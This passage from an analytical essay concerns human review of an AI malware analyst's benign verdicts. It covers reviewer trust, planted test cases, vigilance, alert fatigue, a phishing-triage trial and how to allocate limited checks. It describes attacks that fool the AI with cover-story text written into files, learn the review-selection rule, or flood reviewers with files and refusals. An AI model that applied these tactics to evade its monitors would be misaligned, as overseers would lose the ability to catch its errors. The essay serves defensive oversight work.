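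An attacker could exploit that willingness. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 people right and wrong AI answers to general-knowledge questions, all with plausible explanations. People who based their trust on the explanation trusted the wrong answers about as much as the right ones, while those who used their own knowledge trusted the wrong answers much less. The participants were mostly judging answers outside their own field, and the study measured stated trust, so it doesn't show how many experts would act on a false explanation.

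Explanations that cite specific evidence may help reviewers. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that explanations citing details from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. For malware, a counterfactual such as "Without the text describing this file as a security product, the verdict would be malicious" might be even more useful. Software could test this by running the model twice, once with the file's descriptions of itself removed. If the verdict changed, the reviewer would know that it depended on text the attacker could have written. Nobody has tested whether reviewers would make better decisions with this information.

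### Track records and early failures

Reviewers also form their own impression of an AI as they use it. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) observed people sorting simulated alerts with an AI's help. Some came to accept its recommendations almost automatically. Others who received misleading recommendations early on kept checking and overriding the AI even after it improved. Participants also accepted firmly worded recommendations more readily than cautious ones.

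These findings are plausible, but the evidence is weak. The participants were human, though not all were professional analysts, and the paper gives neither their number nor any statistical test. The design is also contradictory, because the paper compares people who met an early misleading recommendation with people who did not, even though all participants saw the same alerts in the same order. Perhaps the first group were those who noticed the mistake. If so, they may have been more careful from the start, and the early failure may not have changed their behaviour.

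A reviewer's opinion of the AI is also a poor measure of its accuracy. In the experiment by van Gerwen and colleagues, disagreeing with a recommendation was the only factor that made participants see it as biased, whether they thought it came from a person or an AI. Reviewers who rate an AI from memory may likewise be rating how often it agreed with them.

A written record of the AI's test results for each type of case would be a better basis for trust. It might show that the AI wrongly cleared 12 of 20 test files with a cover story and one of 40 files without one. A centre cannot get these figures from its normal queue because it doesn't know which cleared files were malicious.

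A test of whether people catch an AI's errors has to include some errors. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* describes a Microsoft trial in which 167 security analysts reviewed a queue of 25 emails. One group saw the AI's verdicts, a second saw the emails in the same order with no mention of AI, and a third saw them in random order. This design let the researchers separate the benefit of the ordering from that of the verdicts. But the AI had judged every email correctly, so they could not measure its effect on the analysts' trust or diligence.

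### Planting test cases

A planted test case is a file that the centre already knows to be malicious or harmless and puts in the normal queue without telling the reviewer. Airports have long used this method. Software adds the image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener soon afterwards that it was a test. Telling the screener promptly gives them practice and prevents a search for a bomb that doesn't exist.

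Many companies test their staff in a similar way with fake phishing emails. A low click rate in these drills may only mean that the emails were easy to spot, so a centre should measure the difficulty of its test cases first. For phishing, *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) offers synthetic workplace emails that people have already classified. Participants were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, for both phishing and legitimate emails. Recording reviewers' confidence is also useful, because a reviewer who was sure of a wrong answer may need different training from one who was guessing.

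Planted cases can measure the AI and its reviewers separately. Suppose a centre plants 60 malicious files. The AI clears 20 of them, and reviewers accept five of those 20 verdicts:

AI miss rate = 20 ÷ 60 = 33%

reviewer miss rate after an AI miss = 5 ÷ 20 = 25%

overall miss rate = 5 ÷ 60 = 8%

The centre could not tell from the overall rate alone whether it needed a better AI or better reviews. These figures apply only if a person reviews every benign verdict. If the centre automatically closes cases that the AI judges benign, all 20 files get through.

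A very accurate AI may make too few mistakes to test the reviewers. The centre can then give them a prepared report with a wrong verdict and a believable explanation. To calculate relative self-reliance, it also needs to record each reviewer's opinion before showing them the report. The test should also include harmless files, among them real security products and files the AI has wrongly flagged. Otherwise, a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting every benign verdict.

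Planting test files carries some risk. The centre has to keep live malware away from working computers and stop a test from setting off a real emergency response. Reviewers may also start to dismiss strange files as "probably a test", so they should treat every file as real until told otherwise. Because planted cases make malware more common in the queue, reviewers may also be more alert to it than usual.

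### What a clean test result proves

If the AI misses none of 60 planted malicious files, its true miss rate could still be about 5%. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 4.9%

For a quick estimate after a test with no misses, divide 3 by the number of cases. The same method gives these bounds for other results:

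| Result | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0 misses in 6 cases | 39% |
| 0 misses in 60 cases | 4.9% |
| 1 miss in 60 cases | 7.7% |
| 0 misses in 300 cases | 1.0% |

The first row applies when a centre divides up its results. If it splits 60 test cases evenly among ten kinds of attack, each kind gets six cases, and a perfect score is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 39% for any one kind. The same is true of ten reviewers with six cases each, so a centre should not use a test of this size to rank its staff.

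The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and typical of the attacks in question. Sixty copies of one file with small changes may amount to little more than a single test. The bound covers only the kinds of attack the centre planted. For example, a test using only direct instructions would not have revealed Gemini's weakness to the cover stories in the ALIBI experiment.

A measured miss rate can also go out of date when the model or its instructions change, or when a new kind of attack appears. The centre should record which version it tested and treat a major update as untested until it passes the tests again.

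### Whether calibrated trust is enough

In *Accountable partial understanding* (October 2026), Dykstra argues that calibrated trust is necessary for security but not sufficient. Attackers can manipulate the information on which people base their trust, for example by causing misleading summaries. People may also lack the time, evidence or authority to act on their doubts. Dykstra calls someone in this position a "liability sink" because they take the blame for decisions they had no real chance to challenge.

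Dykstra's alternative starts from the fact that nobody fully understands these systems. It sets six conditions for acting responsibly on partial understanding. For a benign verdict on a file, they might mean the following:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Limited scope and stated assumptions | The report says that the AI read 40 of 1,000 functions and assumed the rest were harmless |
| Evidence that people can inspect | The reviewer can open the code behind each claim without relying on the AI's description |
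| Assigned responsibility | A named person accepts the remaining uncertainty |
| Visible unknowns | The report says that nobody has tested what the program does after a certain date |
| Ability to act | The reviewer has the time and authority to hold the file |
| Maintenance over time | The centre reconsiders the verdict if the evidence or assumptions behind it change |

The 10,000-file example supports the claim that calibrated trust is not enough. A perfectly calibrated reviewer would know that 43 of the 143 benign verdicts on self-described security products were wrong, but not which 43. Calibrated trust gives the reviewer a reason to look closer, but they also need evidence, such as whether a file has a valid signature, to find the malicious files, and the authority to stop them.

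Some reviewers may not need calibrated trust. A centre could require a signature check for every file that describes itself as a security product. A reviewer who followed that rule would catch unsigned impostors even if they trusted the AI far too much. But whoever wrote the rule would need to know where the AI was unreliable, so Dykstra's claim is more convincing for the organisation than for each person in it.

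Dykstra's paper reports no experiment, so there is no evidence yet that centres which meet the six conditions miss fewer attacks. It proposes two measures. Evidence linkage is whether people can trace each claim to evidence, assumptions and a responsible person. Invalidation latency is how long the system takes to detect that an earlier conclusion no longer holds. To test the latter, an auditor could change a tool's permissions or remove a data source, then time how long the affected verdicts take to come up for review.

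An attacker could still defeat a simple measure of evidence linkage, because a claim linked to the file's own product description would count as well supported even if the attacker wrote that description. Dykstra acknowledges that attackers may target the evidence but leaves open how to defend against this. Marking what the attacker could have written, as the reviewer did in the Norvale case, solves part of the problem.

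## Dividing limited review time

Ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day on checks, at five minutes per check, can open 720 files. In the 10,000-file example with 50 cover stories, the AI analyst cleared 9,561 files, 61 of them wrongly. If the team picked 720 of the cleared files at random, it would on average open between four and five of the wrong ones:

720 × 61 ÷ 9,561 = 4.6

Opening all the cleared files would take about 800 hours, and the team has 60, so most benign verdicts will stand unreviewed. A centre can still choose which files people open. It can also influence how many errors they recognise, because a reviewer may open a wrongly cleared file and still agree with the AI.

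### Competing tasks and long sessions

In research on automation, complacency means checking a system too little because it usually works. It depends heavily on what else a person has to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people whose only task was to monitor an automated system detected its failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) describes complacency as a problem that arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for limited attention. Reviewers who check benign verdicts between urgent alerts work under those conditions. Setting aside an hour for benign verdicts alone takes no extra staff time and is probably the least expensive improvement a centre can make.

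Attention also fades during a long session. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces research on this to Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, in which people watched or listened for occasional brief signals. They detected fewer after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes made the decline much smaller.

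Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline in vigilance one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology but describe its explanation as an open problem. People may get worse at telling signals from noise, become more reluctant to report a doubtful signal, or stop looking for a while.

The decline may be smaller in file review, because a suspicious file stays on the screen until the reviewer has finished with it, whereas Mackworth's signals disappeared. Breaks take little enough time to be worth trying anyway. A 30-second pause after every five-minute check would reduce the team's capacity from 720 files to about 654, and would make up for that loss if reviewers then recognised 10% more of the errors in the files they opened. Rotating people between benign verdicts and other work every half hour might have the same benefit, provided they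 do one job at a time.

### Errors that rarely appear

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. The best evidence from real work comes from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. With these included, about 1% of the scans showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read only the 100 added scans in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

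All six laboratory readers found seven of the fifteen cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic. The settings also differed in that the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and no patient depended on them, but that should have made them less careful, if anything.

In the 10,000-file example, only 0.6% of the benign verdicts are wrong, so errors are rarer than cancers were in that clinic. A more accurate AI analyst would make errors rarer still, and reviewers might then miss a larger share of them.

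The problem seems to be mostly reluctance. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to distinguish targets from everything else did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which may mean the average overstates the effect. Fixed rules, such as the signature rule for self-described security products, could counter the reluctance because reviewers don't have to feel sure before acting on them.

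Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that told people after every item whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. It would therefore be safer to reveal the answer after each planted test case than to confirm every correct "benign" judgment.

The rarity of each kind of attack matters, as well as the rarity of attacks overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. When an item appeared more than 1% of the time, players spotted it in 92% of cases. They spotted the 30 rarest items, which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, in only 27% of cases. Similarly, a reviewer who often sees fake security products may still miss an unfamiliar kind of attack.

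Attempts to help people find rare targets have mostly had disappointing results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in which neither forcing people to respond more slowly nor having two people search together helped. Short bursts of frequent targets with feedback did help, but they also increased false alarms. A centre could try this by starting a session with several planted malicious files, and should expect some extra escalations afterwards.

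Some of these misses may be slips that people would correct if they could. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people answer faster when targets are rare, and that letting them take back a hasty answer prevented many misses. An undo button is worth having, but people may not use it much. In an experiment with intrusion alarms, participants could revisit any answer but changed only 10 of 2,704 decisions.

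### False alarms and alert fatigue

That experiment, *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), tested how false alarms affect the people who sort them. Its 52 participants, recruited mainly through a university, played junior analysts. Each alarm showed one user logging in from two distant cities within a short time, and participants had to escalate or dismiss it. In one group, half of the alarms were false; in the other, 86% were, which is closer to the rate in real systems. The results below are medians for the 51 people whose data the researchers kept.

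| Measure | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalations that were correct | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The drop in the share of correct escalations in the second row is probably due to the mix of alarms rather than worse judgement. The reported averages imply that the first group escalated about 28% of the false alarms it saw and the second group about 23%. But the second group saw 43 false alarms instead of 25, and only seven true ones. If the first group had reviewed those same alarms with its own error rates, about 31% of its escalations would have been correct.

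The extra time is more interesting, because both groups judged the same number of alarms. People may have worked harder to verify alarms they didn't trust, or false alarms may take longer to judge. The study did not separate these explanations. It also found no significant difference in the share of true alarms that people caught, but with only seven true alarms per person, it could easily have missed a real difference. The paper cites an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock with malicious emails, in which detection got worse only when 99% of the emails were harmless. Benign verdicts make up a similar share of the 10,000-file example.

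Alert fatigue builds up over months, so an hour in a computer lab can't reproduce it. Ndichu and colleagues define it by three quantities that a centre can measure: the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, the share of harmless alerts that people call malicious, and the fall in accuracy during a shift. Fatigue sets in when any of these exceeds what the centre can tolerate. Analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alerts, skimming by severity and relying on the tool's own severity score. Each of these habits helps an attacker who can turn a "malicious" verdict into a "suspicious" one.

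Figures for alert volume are easy to find but not very good. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) quotes an average of 4,484 alerts a day per team and says teams could not deal with 67% of them. The numbers come from a 2023 report by Vectra AI, which sells detection products. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of alert screening and found that only a small subset had evidence from working security centres.

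### Microsoft's phishing trial

The strongest evidence that an AI can relieve this pressure comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. James Bono of Microsoft tested the company's own product with analysts from outside the company. Analysts using the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate as measured by the F1 score, which rose from 0.53 to 0.93. This score combines the share of malicious emails caught with the share of malicious verdicts that were right.

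Both headline figures assume that analysts read only the emails the agent flagged and accept its benign verdicts on the rest. In the trial, the analysts read every email in their queue, and Bono then calculated what the results would have been if they had read only the flagged ones. About 83% of the gain in speed came from skipping the emails the agent had cleared. The figures also depend on the agent having made no errors on the trial's emails. With an agent that caught 80% of malicious emails and was right in 80% of its malicious verdicts, and with more malicious emails in the queue, the gain in speed fell to 3.1 times.

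The emails were real emails that Microsoft employees had reported, and none was written to fool the agent. To see how analysts would respond to mistakes, Bono changed the agent's verdict on some emails and attached a plausible justification taken from another email. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email with a false "benign" verdict.

| | Analysts who saw the agent's verdict | Analysts without the agent |
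|---|---|---|
| Missed the malicious email that the agent had "cleared" | 46% | 17% |
| Correctly cleared harmless emails that the agent had cleared | 86% | 65% |

In Bono's study, analysts who saw an agent's false verdict still caught 54% of the malicious emails it had cleared, while those without the agent caught 83%. Closing these emails automatically would catch none. The results therefore support having people check a sample of cleared cases without telling them the verdict. Bono instead concludes that there is little point in showing analysts cleared emails, since they mostly agree with the agent. That may be reasonable for ordinary errors at low volume.

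This would produce more false alarms, because the analysts without the agent also called 35% of the harmless emails malicious. They caught more of the agent's misses partly because they flagged more emails overall. If the trial's miss rates applied to file review, the team that opened 4.6 wrong verdicts a day would recognise about 2.5 of them with the verdict on the screen and 3.8 without it.

### Choosing which verdicts to check

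Which files the team checks matters much more than either of those numbers. In the 10,000-file example, 143 of the cleared files describe themselves as security products, and 43 of those are malicious. Checking all 143 takes about 12 hours. If the team spends its other 577 checks at random on the remaining 9,418 cleared files, 18 of which are malicious, it will review about one more wrong verdict. In the same 60 hours, it will have reviewed about 44 wrong verdicts, compared with 4.6 if it had chosen every file at random.

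Selection also makes errors common enough that reviewers keep expecting them, since about 6% of the files they open are malicious, compared with 0.6% under random checking. To extend this benefit to the random files, the centre can mix them with the selected files in one queue without labelling which is which.

Ranking files by possible damage gives a different review order. Suppose that 200 of the cleared files came from a payroll server, that three of those verdicts are wrong, and that a miss there does 100 times as much harm as a miss elsewhere. Checking those 200 files covers only three of the 61 wrong verdicts, but those three account for 84% of the total harm (300 of 358 units).

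The cost threshold that Chowdhury and Tanvir use can show whether a file deserves a closer look. It can't show which to open first when too many qualify. For that, a centre can estimate what each minute of checking is worth:

value per minute = chance the verdict is wrong × harm of a miss × chance the reviewer recognises the error ÷ minutes per check

If reviewers recognise half of the errors they open, five-minute checks compare as follows.

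| Type of cleared file | Chance the verdict is wrong | Harm of a miss | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the payroll server | 1.5% | 100 | 0.15 |
| Describes itself as a security product | 30% | 1 | 0.03 |
| All others | 0.2% | 1 | 0.0002 |

The team should open the payroll files first and the self-described security products next. Together, the two groups need at most 343 checks, less than half of the day's capacity. Rough estimates of the chances and harms are enough to set this order because the values differ so much. The team can estimate the chances from planted cases.

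### Why some checks must stay random

Randomly checking some ordinary files is worthwhile despite those figures, because attackers can learn the selection rule. They might read the vendor's documentation or notice which of their files survive.

Suppose the attackers disguise their malware as printer software instead of security software, and this fools the AI equally well. The 43 wrong verdicts move into the large group of ordinary files. The team still checks every self-described security product, now 100 harmless ones, and finds no errors. If the team did no other checks, the AI would appear from its records to have improved.

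The other 620 checks, made at random, would now include about four wrong verdicts a day, up from about one. If reviewers recognise half of them, they would report about two a day instead of roughly one every two days, a change that would be hard to overlook within a week. Each discovery can also lead to others, because the reviewer can search all the other cleared files for the same text or code.

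A smaller random sample gives a slower warning. If the centre reserved only a tenth of its time, or 72 checks, it would recognise one of these files about every four days. That delay might be acceptable for ordinary laptops, but an attacker inside a payroll system could do a lot of damage in that time.

Software should draw the sample, because people who choose files "at random" tend to choose ones that look interesting or quick to review. The draw must also be unpredictable. If it depended on a file's fingerprint, for example, an attacker who knew the method could alter the file slightly until it fell outside the sample.

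Conklin and colleagues include a similar safeguard in their proposed design for a submarine's cyber-defence display. The system records every alert it handles alone and regularly forces a human review of some of them, partly to keep the operator from approving everything by habit. They have not yet tested the design on operators.

### Brief checks, deep checks and second reviewers

Whether to check many files briefly or a few thoroughly depends on how much a brief check can detect. Suppose that a five-minute check recognises 50% of wrong verdicts and a 20-minute check recognises 90%. Leaving the payroll server aside, the team could spend its 60 hours in these ways:

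| Plan | Wrong verdicts opened | Wrong verdicts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 180 deep checks at random | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 720 brief checks at random | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Brief checks of the 143 self-described security products, and 577 at random elsewhere | 44.1 | 22.1 |
| Two independent brief checks of each of the 143, and 434 single ones at random elsewhere | 43.8 | 32.7 |
| Deep checks of the 143, and 148 brief ones at random elsewhere | 43.3 | 38.8 |

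When the team can check only a fraction of the files, brief checks work better than deep ones, because four brief checks take as long as one deep check and each is more than half as effective. Once a warning sign has narrowed the group enough for the team to check every file in it, the team gains more by checking those files in depth than by checking others. Checking the flagged files in depth finds the most errors now, but it leaves few random checks to detect a change in attackers' tactics.

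The 50% is the least reliable number in the table. A reviewer who spends five minutes reading the AI's explanation of a well-made cover story may notice almost nothing wrong. If brief checks caught fewer than 22.5% of wrong verdicts, deep checks of randomly chosen cases would find more of them per hour. The five minutes are therefore better spent on a quick outside check, such as the signature check in the Norvale case.

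The fourth plan assumes that two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If both believe the same false story, the second check adds nothing, and they recognise about 22 errors, no more than with single checks. This is another reason for the second reviewer to work blind. Searching together did not help in the experiments by Wolfe and colleagues. Planted cases are not a substitute for a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each case.

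### Floods of files and refusals

An attacker can also use up the reviewers' time. Suppose someone submits 1,000 harmless files whose text describes them as security products. The group the team wants to check in full grows from 143 files to 1,143, and checking them all would take 95 hours. If the team spends its whole day on brief checks within the group, it will open about 27 of the 43 malicious files and recognise 13 or 14 as malicious. It will also have no time left for random checks.

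The centre can limit the damage from a surge of files by reserving time for random checks and keeping it reserved however many files arrive. It can group files with nearly identical code and check several from each group, though it shouldn't clear the rest of a group just because the files share a name or description. For the most valuable systems, it can hold unchecked files until someone has time to review them. Some employees will then have to wait for harmless programs, which is unpleasant but better than letting attackers get malicious files through by overwhelming the reviewers.

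Flooding would be more effective against a system that filters alerts more strictly when its operator is busy. In the design by Conklin and colleagues, the software estimates how much attention the operator can spare and shows fewer low-risk alerts when that falls. They warn that an adversary may influence alert volume, but they also list it as an input to the estimate. An attacker could therefore send a burst of noise to reduce what the operator sees. The software does lower the threshold for showing alerts when outside connections make an attack more likely, but this would help only if the risk score for the real attack were accurate.

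Attackers can similarly exploit a rule that automatically sends every refusal to a person. Checking 20 refused files a day would take the team under two hours, but an attacker could easily cause 500 refusals, which would take 42 hours. The team should therefore hold each refused file and first run it in isolation or put it through another automatic check, sending it to a person only if doubt remains. Ordinary files rarely cause refusals, so a sudden rise is itself worth investigating.

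The volume of material to review is already growing, even without attackers deliberately flooding reviewers. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, so reviewers will mostly see more cases of the kinds they already handle.

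Code reviewers face the same pressure from their own colleagues. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that developers later reversed did not rise. That is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but less so about a carefully planted flaw, because developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem.

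If the queue in the 10,000-file example doubled and the team stayed the same size, 720 random checks a day would still include 4.6 wrong verdicts, but out of 122 instead of 61.
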